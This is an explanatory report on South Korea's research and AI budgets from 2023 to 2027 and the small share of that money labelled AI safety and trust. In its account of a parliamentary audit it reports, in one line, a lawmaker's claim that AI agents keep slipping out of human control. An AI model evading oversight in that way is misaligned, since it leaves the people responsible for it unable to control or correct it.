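# South Korea's 2024 research budget cut, its AI spending surge and the money for AI safety

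## How South Korea funds research and AI, and how the totals moved from 2023 to 2027

South Korea's central government spends a little under 5% of its budget on research and development. For 2024, the government of President Yoon Suk Yeol cut that money by about 15%, arguing that too much of it went to inefficient and habitual projects. Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025 after Yoon's impeachment and removal, raised research spending to record levels and nearly tripled state spending on artificial intelligence (AI) in one year.

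AI safety means finding out how AI systems fail or do harm, and making them reliable enough to use. In Korea, much of this work went by an older name, trustworthiness research, and was funded by ordinary research grants, so the 2024 cut could affect it. The later AI money went mainly to chips, data and domestic models; about 0.3% of the science ministry's proposed AI budget for 2027 is labelled safety and trust. Judging how the cut and the later spending affected this work requires first knowing what each total counts, because officials and journalists quote at least two figures for the cut and three for AI spending, most of them correct.

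One trillion won is a little under $700 million. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) put 9.9 trillion won at $6.7 billion, or about 1,480 won to the dollar.

### The budget year

The budget follows the calendar year, and work on the research part starts the March before. In March 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT announced its priorities for 2027 research, led by AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI-driven innovation at forefront in 2027 gov't R&D policy vision* (2026). In May the other ministries defend their projects. In 2026, 166 outside experts reviewed the plans of 32 ministries and agencies in five days of briefings, according to The Asia Business Daily's *R&D Budget Overhaul Begins*. The experts ask whether a project needs state money, whether the sum is reasonable and whether somebody else is already doing the same work,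 and that year they had AI software to flag overlaps for the first time. The science ministry then has until the end of June to write an allocation plan.

That plan covers what Korean officials call main research, which is most of the total. The budget ministry, which the Lee government split off from the finance ministry, handles general research, such as the humanities and social sciences. The iNews24 reporter 정 (2026) wrote in *[2027 예산안] 내년 정부 R&D 예산 39조5000억, 올해보다 11.2%↑* that the science ministry had allocated 33.8 trillion won, or 86%, of the 39.5 trillion that the cabinet proposed for 2027. The two parts are combined only in the cabinet's proposal, so the summer figure always looks low. In June 2024 the science ministry announced 24.5 trillion won for the following year; by late August the government's figure was 29.7 trillion, mostly because it included general research.

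The cabinet approves the whole budget in late August or at the start of September. In 2026 it did so on 1 September and planned to send the proposal to the National Assembly two days later. The Assembly's legal deadline is 2 December, which it often misses. It passed the 2024 budget, which contained the research cut, on 21 December 2023. It passed the 2027 budget on the day of the deadline, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions. Members had cut 6.2 trillion won from the cabinet's proposal and added 10.3 trillion, for a total of 825 trillion. *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) quotes the floor leader of a smaller party, the Rebuilding Korea Party, who complained that disputed items had gone to a small group that keeps no minutes.

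The Assembly makes only small changes to the research budget, though. Across the four budgets from 2024 to 2027, its final figure never differed from the cabinet's proposal by more than about 2.4%. The largest change came in December 2023, when members restored 621.7 billion won of the cabinet's proposed cuts. The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's National R&D Budget 26.5 Trillion Won* lists where most of it went: 207.8 billion to basic research, 178.2 billion to company research, 43.4 billion to large research equipment, 38.8 billion to the state institutes and 33.6 billion to new technology. Though small relative to the total, the restored money mattered a great deal to laboratories, because it reduced the cut to continuing basic-research projects from the planned 25% or so to about 10%.

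The government can ask the Assembly for a supplementary budget during the year, which makes years harder to compare. The science ministry reports its 2027 proposal of 29.6 trillion won as a rise of 24.5% compared with the 2026 supplementary budget. The Lee government has also created a Future Response Fund, starting in 2027, and wanted to be able to change the fund's spending mid-year without a new budget, as 박 (2026) explains in *821조 슈퍼예산 편성...AI·반도체·청년 미래대응 집중*. The money comes from unexpectedly high tax revenue, much of it from the chip boom, and one of the fund's stated purposes is to make Korea a leading AI power. The Assembly agreed to the fund, but reduced its 2027 project spending from 45.4 to 39 trillion won and let the government shift only 20% on its own authority instead of 30%. The government may therefore still move some of the AI money for 2027 after the vote.

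### Who spends it

The science ministry is both the referee and the largest spender on research. It would receive 14.1 trillion won, or 36%, of the research budget proposed for 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.6조…AI 9.4조원 '84.3% 증액'*. In the 2026 proposal, the industry ministry came next among those with published figures, at 6.2 trillion, and the health ministry had 1.1 trillion. The science ministry's total budget is a poor guide to its research spending, because less than half goes to research and the ministry also runs the post office. Its total fell by only 1.6% in 2024, partly because the cabinet's proposal cut research but raised postal spending by 800 billion won.

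Most of the money then goes to agencies, laboratories and firms. The Institute of Information and Communications Technology Planning and Evaluation (IITP) awards the ministry's digital research grants, and much of the academic work on trustworthy AI has depended on it. The ministry's digital research budget was 1.68 trillion won in 2026. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's survey *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026) breaks that down into 1.04 trillion for developing technology, 308 billion for training people, 274 billion for shared facilities, and small amounts for commercialisation and international work. According to Edaily's *과기정통부, 내년 ICT R&D 23.6% 증액…2조755억 '역대 최대'* (2026), the ministry proposed a 23.6% increase to 2.08 trillion won for 2027, with 662 billion of that total for AI chips, data centres, and robots and other physical AI.

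The government-funded research institutes received 4.0 trillion won in 2026. One of them is ETRI, the electronics and telecommunications institute, which has housed the Korean AI Safety Institute since November 2024. The institutes receive a yearly contribution from the state and earn additional money from commissioned projects. The project money covers research costs and part of the institutes' wages, so a cut in it can affect salaries. The Lee government plans to phase out this project-based system by 2030 and fund the institutes mainly through the direct contribution.

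Universities compete for basic research grants, which were budgeted at 3.4 trillion won in 2026. Small firms and start-ups had another 3.4 trillion won for research. Companies also receive substantial AI support outside research grants, such as the use of chips bought by the state.

### The research budget

| Year | Cabinet proposal (trillion won) | Final budget (trillion won) | Change in the final budget |
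|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 31.1 (29.3 on the later definition) | |
| 2024 | 25.9 | 26.5 | −14.7%, or −9.4% like for like |
| 2025 | 29.7 | 29.6 | +11.5% |
| 2026 | 35.3 | 35.5 | +19.9% |
| 2027 | 39.5 | 39.4 | +11.0% |

The Assembly passed 35.5 trillion won for 2026. The 35.3 trillion that many accounts give was the cabinet's proposal. For 2027, the Assembly reduced the proposal by about 75 billion won, as 정 (2026) reports in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*. Research money grew by almost half in the three years after the 2024 cut.

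In 2027, total spending rises by 13.3% and research spending by 11.0%, so research's share of the total slips from 4.9% to about 4.8%. The Lee government had set a target of 5% by 2027. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* predicted that scientists would be disappointed by this and reported a worry that the emphasis on AI will crowd out basic science.

### Why the cut is both 14.7% and 9.4%

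Both percentages describe the same final budget for 2024. They differ over 2023.

While it was cutting research, the Yoon government also changed what counts as research. It cited international standards, and moved education programmes and some others out of the research category into general spending. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT's Budget for Next Year 18.3 Trillion Won* gives the amount as 1.8 trillion won. That money is inside the 31.1 trillion of 2023 and outside the 26.5 trillion of 2024, so anyone who simply subtracts one from the other counts a change of label as a loss. Taking it out of 2023 gives a fair base:

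- On the old base, 31.1 − 26.5 = 4.6 trillion won, a fall of 14.7%.
- The restated base for 2023 is 31.1 − 1.8 = 29.3 trillion won.
- On the restated base, 29.3 − 26.5 = 2.8 trillion won, a fall of about 9.5%.

The science ministry's own figure is 9.4%, presumably because it used unrounded amounts. The figure comes from a ministry table reproduced in a University of Seoul briefing, *2026년도 R&D 예산 규모 및 전략*. Nearly two fifths of the apparent 4.6 trillion won cut was relabelling, and the rest was a real reduction. These figures don't show whether each relabelled programme kept its money in its new category. The cabinet originally proposed a larger cut of 5.2 trillion won on paper, or 3.4 trillion excluding relabelling. The Asia Business Daily reported the 3.4 trillion won cut as a fall of 0.9%, which must be a misprint for 10.9%.

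The smaller percentage better measures the overall cut, but it understates the cut to the kind of research that includes AI. In the same ministry table, main research falls by 11.3% to 21.9 trillion won, which implies a base of about 24.7 trillion. General research would then have been about 4.6 trillion in both years. If so, almost all of the real cut fell on the science ministry's part of the budget, which includes technology grants.

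The choice of 2023 baseline also determines when the budget recovered. The 2025 budget of 29.6 trillion won is just above the restated 2023 figure of 29.3 trillion, so the government could say it had reversed the cut within a year, but it is still below the original figure of 31.1 trillion. Opposition lawmakers objected on other grounds. *Next Year's R&D Budget 29.7 Trillion Won*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports their calculation that the 2025 proposal was 4.2% smaller than the 2023 budget after inflation. The dispute no longer mattered by 2026, when the budget reached 35.5 trillion won, well above the 2023 level by any of these measures.

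### The AI budget is a different kind of total

The government AI budget is the total of everything that ministries label as AI, and research is only one part of it. The science ministry holds a little over half of the budget.

| Year | Government AI budget, all ministries (trillion won) | Science ministry's AI budget (trillion won) | AI research in the national research budget (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
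| 2025 | somewhat over 3.3 (implied) | 3.4 (on an earlier grouping) | 1.1 (implied) |
| 2026 | 10.1 proposed, 9.9 final | 5.1 final | 2.3 proposed, 2.4 final |
| 2027 | about 16.5 proposed (implied) | 9.4 proposed and final | 4.1 proposed, 4.0 final |

The final AI budget for 2026 is 9.9 trillion won, which MLex reported had "nearly tripled" from the year before. The cabinet had proposed 10.1 trillion won, a figure that still appears in places such as the title of *The ₩10.1 Trillion AI Budget*, a page on an anonymous website. The 2027 total of 16.5 trillion won is an inference supported by two separate reports. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, gives the science ministry's 9.42 trillion won as 57% of the government's AI budget, which implies that total. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding*, reports a 67% rise, which gives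 the same total when applied to the 9.9 trillion won for 2026. The Assembly left the science ministry's part at 9.4 trillion won in December, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

The figures for 2025 are less reliable. The University of Seoul's briefing says the science ministry spent 3.44 trillion won that year under the heading of AI transformation. That is about as much as the whole government's AI budget for 2025, if the 2026 figure nearly tripled it. Other ministries surely spent something on AI, so the two numbers almost certainly use different definitions. The 2026 figures are also odd, because the ministry's AI heading rose from 4.46 trillion won in the proposal to 5.1 trillion in the final budget while the total for all ministries fell. The most likely explanation is that officials moved programmes between headings. AI spending certainly rose steeply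 after 2025, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

The AI budget and the research budget overlap only in part. The AI budget includes the 3.85 trillion won that the science ministry wants for equipment, namely 10,000 of NVIDIA's next-generation processors. It also includes 250 billion won for a free chatbot and AI agents for the whole population, part of which is rent for the chips that run them. The interior ministry plans to spend 1.47 trillion won on what it calls AI democratic government, which also covers cloud migration and the upkeep of public computer systems, as 강 (2026) reports in *행안부, 내년 AI 민주정부에 1.47조 투입…클라우드 전환도 확대*. The research budget includes a lunar lander and a fusion reactor, which are not in the AI budget.

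AI research is part of both the research budget and the AI budget. The research plan for 2026 gave it 2.3 trillion won and the final budget 2.4 trillion, which is about a quarter of that year's AI budget and 7% of the research budget. In 2027 AI research is again about a quarter of the AI budget, but 10% of the research budget. These shares are approximate because AI research is loosely defined. MLex's *South Korea sets sharp rise in 2026 R&D funding* (2025) notes that other research headings, such as defence equipment, also include AI work.

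In September 2026, the cabinet announced a still larger sum of 21.3 trillion won for "three mega-projects and AI", up from 10.8 trillion. This total covers more than the AI budget. The three projects are semiconductors, robots and other physical AI, and data centres, and their funding extends to the power grid and the water supply. Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) lists a 2.6 trillion won account for the chip industry and 500 billion won of new capital for the state electricity company. The same safety spending would therefore be a smaller share of this total than of the AI budget.

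## The main views on whether AI safety got its due

The science ministry supplied the figures behind the 0.3% share, so the debate in Seoul is mostly about how to interpret them. The Yoon government defended the 2024 cut as a clean-up that would free money for fields such as AI. The Lee government holds that Korea must build its own advanced AI quickly and add safeguards along the way. Some critics respond that speed has taken priority over safety. Others object to putting so much public money into AI and a few very large projects. Yoon's ministers and the critics of concentrated spending said little about AI safety itself, but much of that work depended on the grants and laboratories they were arguing about.

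### The Yoon government: cut widely, then concentrate

In June 2023 President Yoon unexpectedly told officials to review state research projects from scratch and root out what he called a cartel protecting its own interests. After the review, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced on 22 August that spending on main research would fall by 13.9% in 2024, to 21.5 trillion won. Lee blamed reckless spending under the previous president, Moon Jae-in (Park, 2023, *Gov't criticized for neglecting future growth by slashing R&D budget*). Lee also promised more money for biotechnology, AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology, semiconductors, batteries and space.

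The finance minister, Choo Kyung-ho, made a better case that October, when he told a parliamentary audit that the research budget had grown sharply without proper restructuring. About 70% of some 75,000 state-backed projects were small, and the government wanted to move money from wasteful programmes to "challenging and innovative works", according to The Korea Times' *Finance minister calls for R&D budget restructuring to boost efficiency, innovation* (2023). His case rests on a familiar idea in public finance: ministries can keep every programme while the budget grows each year, and only a cut forces them to choose. A young field such as AI safety could gain from a cut if officials spent the savings on strategic fields and counted safety as part of AI.

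Choo's figure is weak evidence of waste, though. A small grant is the normal way to pay for a professor and a few students, so the number of small projects doesn't show how many were useless. Part of the government's plan also conflicted with Choo's call for more daring research. The science ministry planned to close projects that scored badly in evaluations, which gives researchers a reason to avoid anything likely to fail.

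The Democratic Party, then in opposition but with a majority in the Assembly, doubted the official reason and thought the government was cutting because it was short of tax revenue. The motive matters because a ministry that cuts to improve research has to look at what each project does, whereas one that needs to save a fixed sum by a deadline may not. The association of scientists at the state institutes also complained that Yoon's order to set up more joint research with foreign partners had come abruptly and left the institutes baffled.

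### The Lee government: accelerate, and build brakes

President Lee Jae-myung told lawmakers in November 2025 that being one day late in AI means falling a generation behind, according to Heesu Lee's Bloomberg article *South Korea's Lee puts AI centre stage in first budget speech*. The official goal is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The national action plan of February 2026, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, has twelve strategic fields, including computing infrastructure, models, talent, regulatory reform and defence, but none with safety in its name.

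The main advocate of this policy has been Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, whose argument starts from Korea's dependence on foreign AI. The Korean public largely uses American AI services, and Korean industry uses Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bae expects states to control the most advanced models increasingly tightly, almost like nuclear weapons. At a press conference in July 2026, the minister asked whether Koreans could keep using a foreign service if it stopped suddenly or its price rose 20-fold or 100-fold, as 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"*. Bae took encouragement from Kimi K3, a strong model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot had built at fairly low cost. Bae therefore argued that Korea should continue the sovereign foundation model project, the state contest among Korean developers,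 and also attempt a frontier model that could compete with the world's best.

Bae defended that plan after Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, proposed on 12 September that frontier development slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with the general direction. Bae replied four days later in a social media post, arguing that AI needs "speed responsibility" and not speed control. 안 (2026) gives the argument at length in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*. Bae accepted that some dangers deserve serious preparation, including the investment race among leading companies and the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI, but argued that Korea has no room to slow down. Bae wrote that a country already ahead can ease off, but that the situation is completely different for one still catching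 up, because a gap in frontier AI could become a gap in industry, the economy and national security.

In the safety half of the post, Bae argued that Korea should press the accelerator boldly in research and industrial use, and have brakes that work. "Speed is competitiveness and safety is sustainability," Bae wrote. *배경훈 부총리 "대한민국 AI 시계 늦추지 않겠다"…'속도책임' 제시* (김, 2026) describes the brakes as technical and legal safeguards against deepfakes, cyberattacks, privacy violations and upheaval in jobs. Bae said work was under way to prepare for the AI Basic Act, Korea's general AI law, and on a model specialised in security. The same article quotes Park Ji-hwan, head of the company ThinkforBL, who proposed a different kind of brake, letting research continue and deciding separately how far society may use the results.

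On 1 October the National AI Strategy Committee, which co-wrote the action plan, held a seminar on the proposed slowdown. Its vice chair, Ha Jung-woo, conceded that advances in AI had made it more dangerous, as 박 (2026) reports in *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*. The committee proposed developing Korean frontier models and improving verification and control even faster. Lee Han-ul, a vice president at the AI security company AIM Intelligence, called for South Korea to build its own capacity to evaluate and control the risks of AI models, and to cooperate internationally. *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위* (서, 2026) also reports a warning from Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University. Choi said that the law's existing categories, such as high-impact AI and models above a computing threshold, are not enough to manage frontier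 systems.

Lee Han-ul's point is the government's best argument on safety, because a country that can't examine a model itself has to rely on what the developer says about it. But testing a model is a different skill from building one, and it requires good evaluators, computing power and access to the model. A Korean frontier programme would train people and give them one system they could inspect completely, but it wouldn't give them the same access to the American and Chinese models that Koreans mostly use today.

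The argument from catching up also favors pressing on whatever the leading countries do, because Korea would need to keep pace if they raced ahead and could close the gap if they slowed down. At the seminar, Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the Korean model developer Upstage, said Korea should first obtain AI that can improve itself and then consider slowing down in step with the rest of the world. That would postpone the decision until Korea had the kind of system that prompted the warnings. Since the government has ruled out slowing down, safety under this policy depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards work.

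Bae's tone hardened in October. At the National Assembly's yearly audit of the ministry on 6 October, Bae called Amodei's warning self-contradictory, according to 이 (2026), *[2026 국감] 배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*. Bae also told lawmakers that day that Korea needed frontier AI for cyber defence and for problems that earlier systems could not solve, 서 and 안 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"*. By 23 October, Bae was describing frontier AI as a national strategic asset that Korea must secure, according to 이 (2026), *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*.

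On 25 November Bae said that it was important to become competitive in every field of AI and to spread its use, and that the government would build a comprehensive response to threats "on this basis", as quoted by 연 (2026), in *배경훈 "AI 자율 행동 확산...종합 대응 마련할 것"*. This seems to put safeguards second, whereas in the September post they were supposed to arrive together with AI development. One sentence is weak evidence of a change in policy, though.

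### Critics who think safety lost out

At the audit on 6 October, Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the now-governing Democratic Party, turned Bae's comparison against the ministry by asking whether the government was pressing only the accelerator (Edaily, 2026, *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)*). Lee had obtained the ministry's breakdown of its 2027 proposal, which allots 27.4 billion won to safety and trust and 224 times as much to performance and infrastructure. The argument for more safety money was that AI-driven hacking continues and that people keep finding AI agents that slip out of human control (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The ministry promised a safety plan for December.

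This criticism is milder than it sounds. Bae could give Lee Ju-hee more safety money without giving up the frontier programme, and doubling the safety budget would cost less than 1% of what the ministry plans to spend on chips. That also makes the criticism awkward for the government, which can't easily blame a shortage of funds for keeping the safety budget small.

Another exchange that day gave the critics a concrete case of the government not funding a safeguard that its own science ministry had requested. The ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency already use AI to search important infrastructure and software for weaknesses. Lee Ju-hee wanted wider and constant checks, arguing that companies' own inspections alone can't stop attacks by frontier-level AI. The ministry had asked for money to run the agency's new vulnerability centre in 2027, but the cabinet's proposal left it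 out. Bae admitted this, said that other priorities had come first, and promised to work with the Assembly to find the money, as 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] "AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"*. The centre belongs to AI security, which protects systems from outside attack, so the episode doesn't show what happened to safety research. Lee Hoon-ki, from Lee Ju-hee's party, had complained in September that the ministry's spending against hacking equalled only 1.6% of its AI budget, according to 강 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 예산 5조…해킹 대응 예산은 고작 1.6%*.

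The journalist Jeong Jong-oh took the criticism further on 15 October in an iNews24 column, *한쪽으로 치우친 과기정통부의 추* (2026). Jeong compared the ministry to a child asked to choose between a father who wants it to fight and win and a mother who wants it to be safe, and thought it had chosen the father. The column quoted Bae's September statement about sustainability and judged that practice had fallen short of words. Jeong didn't think a broader definition would answer the criticism, because adding AI security to safety and trust would still bring the total to only 2.5% of the AI budget.

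Jeong also argued that the ministry should look for what growth leaves behind as well as produce results, because its minister is a deputy prime minister whose job includes coordinating other ministries. The column lists privacy, safety verification, data rights, the replacement of workers and the digital divide as neglected problems. The budget class it relies on is much narrower, covering safety evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessment. Money for retraining workers or for digital inclusion would address part of Jeong's complaint but would not count toward the 27.4 billion won. The figure is therefore better evidence about the testing of AI systems than about the whole range of harms Jeong had in mind.

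### Critics of the concentration itself

Some researchers worry less about safety than about who will do research once the state has paid for its chips and models. In December 2026, Kim Kee-eung, a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) who heads the National AI Research Hub, responded to the final 2027 budget with the fear that even a much larger AI budget might not put enough into original technology. Kim said that catching up matters, but that the government should also look to the young researchers and students preparing for the future. 김's report on the final AI budget also includes a request from Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University, who wants the government to publish its chip allocation rules early and reserve some chips for university laboratories and small firms.

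Scientists outside AI have a related complaint. The Asia Business Daily's *The Balance Between Artificial Intelligence and Basic Science Is Crucial* described researchers as wary because earlier governments had let them down with slogans such as "Green Growth" and "Creative Economy". Jeong's column reports that workers at the state institutes first supported Lee's plan to end project-based funding but are turning against it. It also reports that Bae has held far more meetings about AI than about the rest of science.

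These researchers can take some comfort from the science ministry's 2027 proposal, which raised spending on advanced technology outside AI by 15.8%, to 12.4 trillion won, according to 서's report on it. That category includes basic research and the state institutes, so AI isn't taking money away from other science in absolute terms. Kim Kee-eung's concern still stands, because it is about how money is divided within AI. A budget can grow quickly and still go mainly to equipment and to work with a deadline. Safety research is at the same disadvantage as other basic research, because it produces no model that a minister can launch and much of it is slow, small in scale and done by students.

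The fiscal critics' first concern is waste. In November 2025 the National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses spending for lawmakers, examined the first of Lee's large AI budgets. It found ten ministries separately managing similar parts of one scheme to commercialise AI products, overlapping projects in public data and medical AI, and a plan for a national institute for general-purpose AI that lacked an organisational structure and a cost estimate. Several programmes had not undergone the preliminary feasibility study, the check on costs and benefits that large projects normally face, partly because the budget system classed them as telecommunications, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025). An official from the office warned that large projects could go ahead without any review of their feasibility.

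A year later Kim Jang-gyeom, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, criticised a unit that the science ministry had set up in July 2026 to hire AI specialists as civil servants and build public AI services itself. The unit advertised 26 posts and chose 11 people, four of whom withdrew. Pay was an obstacle because the normal salary ceiling for 23 of the posts was below 100 million won a year, while AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned about 107 million on average. The Budget Office had noted that the unit's planned services closely resembled the AI agents in the free public AI service that companies were already building for the state. Kim called the unit a duplicate and a waste of taxes, and the opposition sought to cut its entire 2027 budget of 6.8 billion won, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*. That sum is about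 a quarter of the whole safety and trust budget.

On 6 October the same party's Park Jeong-ha demanded records showing who had decided to spend 4.6 trillion won on the frontier programme and where the decision was made. Bae answered that the idea was Bae's own, that the presidential office and the budget authorities had discussed it, and that officials had not yet written up some of the minutes, as 서 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. Later that month Park Jeong-ha warned that a company with 16 trillion won of capital, 11 trillion of it private, could give a favoured group a monopoly privilege.

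Bae replied that the ministry had already changed its plan to avoid this. It had first meant to give the work to the two winners of the sovereign model contest, taking each from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000. It would now hold a separate competition and invest in the winner instead of giving it a grant, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Park Jeong-ha was asking about favouritism, but missing records are also a problem for safety, because outsiders can't check whether anyone planned for testing when setting the programme's budget.

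Kim Jang-gyeom raised safety more directly on 23 October, asking who would pay if the free public AI service gave a pensioner wrong advice about claiming a basic pension. The service relies on several companies and models, and the Assembly's research service thought the state would find it hard to compensate users directly. Bae promised to clarify how responsibility is divided among the companies, as 서 and 안 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"*. A clear liability rule would give companies a reason to test their systems at no cost to the research budget.

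### The facts in dispute

Some of this quarrel is about priorities, and no budget table can settle how much speed a country should give up for safety. Four points are matters of fact:

- Did the 2024 cut reach research on trustworthy and safe AI? Lee Jong-ho promised AI more money while the total fell. If trustworthiness research kept its grants, the Yoon government's claim to have cut selectively looks better, and any neglect of safety must have started later.
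- Does safety work sit inside the model programmes? Bae's policy needs it to, since the government refuses to slow down. If developers must test their models thoroughly to receive public chips and money, the separate safety line understates the effort, and Lee Ju-hee's comparison loses much of its force.
- What counts as safety money? The ministry keeps AI security in a separate class, Jeong added the two together, and Jeong's own list of harms reaches well beyond both. The share changes with each definition, and so does its meaning.
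- Is money what holds safety work back? Lee Ju-hee's demand for a larger budget assumes that it is. Kim Jang-gyeom's example of a funded unit that could fill only seven of its 26 posts suggests that skilled people may be harder to get than won, and evaluators also need access to models and the authority to act on what they find.

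## Did the 2024 cut reduce research on trustworthy and safe AI?

The cut probably reduced this research at the state institutes, where the government planned to cut AI research by more than a quarter. The effect on grants to universities and companies is harder to judge. Some trustworthiness projects from 2022 were due to run well past the cut, and officials started new ones on deepfakes and the ethics of generative AI in 2024. It is unclear how much the older projects lost, because the available totals are for AI as a whole and safety was a small part of it.

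### How AI research could rise and fall in the same year

In August 2023 the cabinet proposed 737.1 billion won for AI in 2024, up from 705.1 billion. Asia Business Daily's *5 Trillion Investment in National Strategic Technology R&D Including AI* lists this sum under research on "national strategic technologies", the fields in which the Yoon government had promised to concentrate its money, so it covers only research. The final figure was 777.2 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Strategic Technology Budget Increased by 3.4 Trillion Won*. Both articles report the same 125.2 billion won for quantum technology, which suggests that their figures were compiled in the same way. If so, funding for AI research grew by about 10% while the national research budget fell by 9.4% like for like.

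The state institutes, however, told Park Wan-joo, an independent lawmaker, that their AI research funding would fall from 95.2 billion won to 68.4 billion, or by 28%. Foreign reporters asked Park Yun-kyu, a vice minister of science, about this in autumn 2023. According to The Korea Times' *Foreign media question Korea's capability in AI after R&D budget cuts*, the vice minister answered that Korean research spending had been inefficient, that the state would keep funding strategic fields, and that the budget would recover in 2025 and 2026.

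Both sets of figures can be right because the institutes did only a small part of the country's AI research. If the 705.1 billion won included their 95.2 billion, universities, companies and other recipients had about 610 billion in 2023 and would get about 669 billion under the cabinet's proposal. They would gain about 59 billion won while the institutes lost 27 billion. The proposal also tied the new money to new purposes, including next-generation generative AI and training specialists in it. A laboratory could win one of the new grants, but the increase did not protect the grant it already had.

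Officials quoted even larger AI totals that autumn, but that money was for putting AI to use, so it is a poor guide to what happened to research. The cabinet wanted 1.2 trillion won to help private companies develop AI technology and services, according to Daum's *Korean gov't to cut R&D budget by $3.8bn, expand AI, bio spending*. The science minister also announced 909 billion won for spreading AI through welfare, health care, schools and public offices.

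Park Yun-kyu said on 23 August 2023 that the research budget for information and communication technology would fall by 21%, but that he saw no significant change for strategic or core technologies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Considers Reducing Base Fare... ICT R&D Budget Down 21%*. If AI was among the technologies spared, the rest of digital research had to fall by more than 21%. Trustworthiness research could fall into either group. A project on explaining a neural network's decisions is plainly AI, but officials might classify work on privacy, software verification or manipulated video as security, software or media research.

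The strategic label did not fully protect a technology either. The ministry said in January 2024 that it had also trimmed strategic technologies whose budgets had recently grown a lot or whose managers had been slow to spend the money. Some AI projects could therefore have lost funding even if the total AI budget grew.

### How a cut reaches a laboratory

Korean research grants often run for several years but are paid in yearly instalments that depend on each year's budget. When a programme's budget falls, its agency can pay every project less, end some projects early, or award fewer new grants. A January briefing by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) included guidelines for continuing projects, whose researchers were already counting on their next instalment.

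Even a modest cut can do a lot of damage because most of a laboratory's costs are people. Suppose a professor has 100 million won a year and has committed 70 million of it to students and a postdoctoral researcher. A 25% cut leaves only 5 million for computing, data and travel. The professor can then stop buying those things or pay people less. The first option is especially hard for AI laboratories, which need computing and data to run the experiments behind their papers.

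Lee Dong Hyun, who researches chip layouts at KAIST, told Korea Pro that because of the cut, projects that should have lasted four or five years had ended after two, and laboratories had trouble getting research funds and buying materials (*South Korea's tech ambitions at risk from government's R&D budget whiplash*, 2024). Lee thought young researchers were the most exposed, and complained that researchers did not know the criteria for the cuts and that officials had ended projects based on their financial potential.

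This is one researcher's account, from a field related to AI safety. But if officials did use financial potential as a test, it was a bad one for safety work, because a method for finding hidden bias in a hiring system may prevent a great deal of harm without earning its inventor anything.

University laboratories also rely on basic research grants, and the total for these grants understates the cut to existing projects. The August 2023 plan reduced basic research funding by 6.2%, from 2.6 to 2.4 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's National R&D Budget Cut by 3.4 Trillion Won*. The Assembly then restored 207.8 billion won, which would bring the total roughly back to its 2023 level. Yet continuing projects still faced a cut of about 10%, as the first section described, probably because part of the money went to new projects. The same could easily have happened within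 AI, where the government was adding money for generative models.

Much of the money the Assembly restored was meant to support researchers and students. Of the 207.8 billion won, 152.8 billion went to basic research projects, 45 billion to new projects for 1,200 postdoctoral researchers, and 10 billion to scholarships and grants for 1,000 graduate students, according to Daum's *National Assembly approves historic 15% cut to R&D budget* (2023). The average was 37.5 million won for each postdoctoral researcher and 10 million for each graduate student. Another 178.2 billion was for low-interest loans to keep as many as 16,000 company researchers employed.

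Such help can keep people in science without keeping them in the same field. A student who lost a place on an explainable-AI project could use a scholarship to work on chatbots instead. Daum's report names no additions for AI, including AI safety. The technologies it names are lunar exploration, sixth-generation mobile networks, air taxis and nuclear power.

Some of the losses lasted beyond 2024. Hiring at public institutions under the science ministry fell sharply at the height of the cuts and has only begun to recover, according to BizHankook's *The Aftermath of the Previous Administration's R&D Budget Cuts Still Persists?*. For a young field, the drop in hiring may matter more than a missed funding instalment, because graduates who take jobs elsewhere often don't come back, while institutions can make up a year's equipment purchases later.

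### The state institutes took a blunt cut

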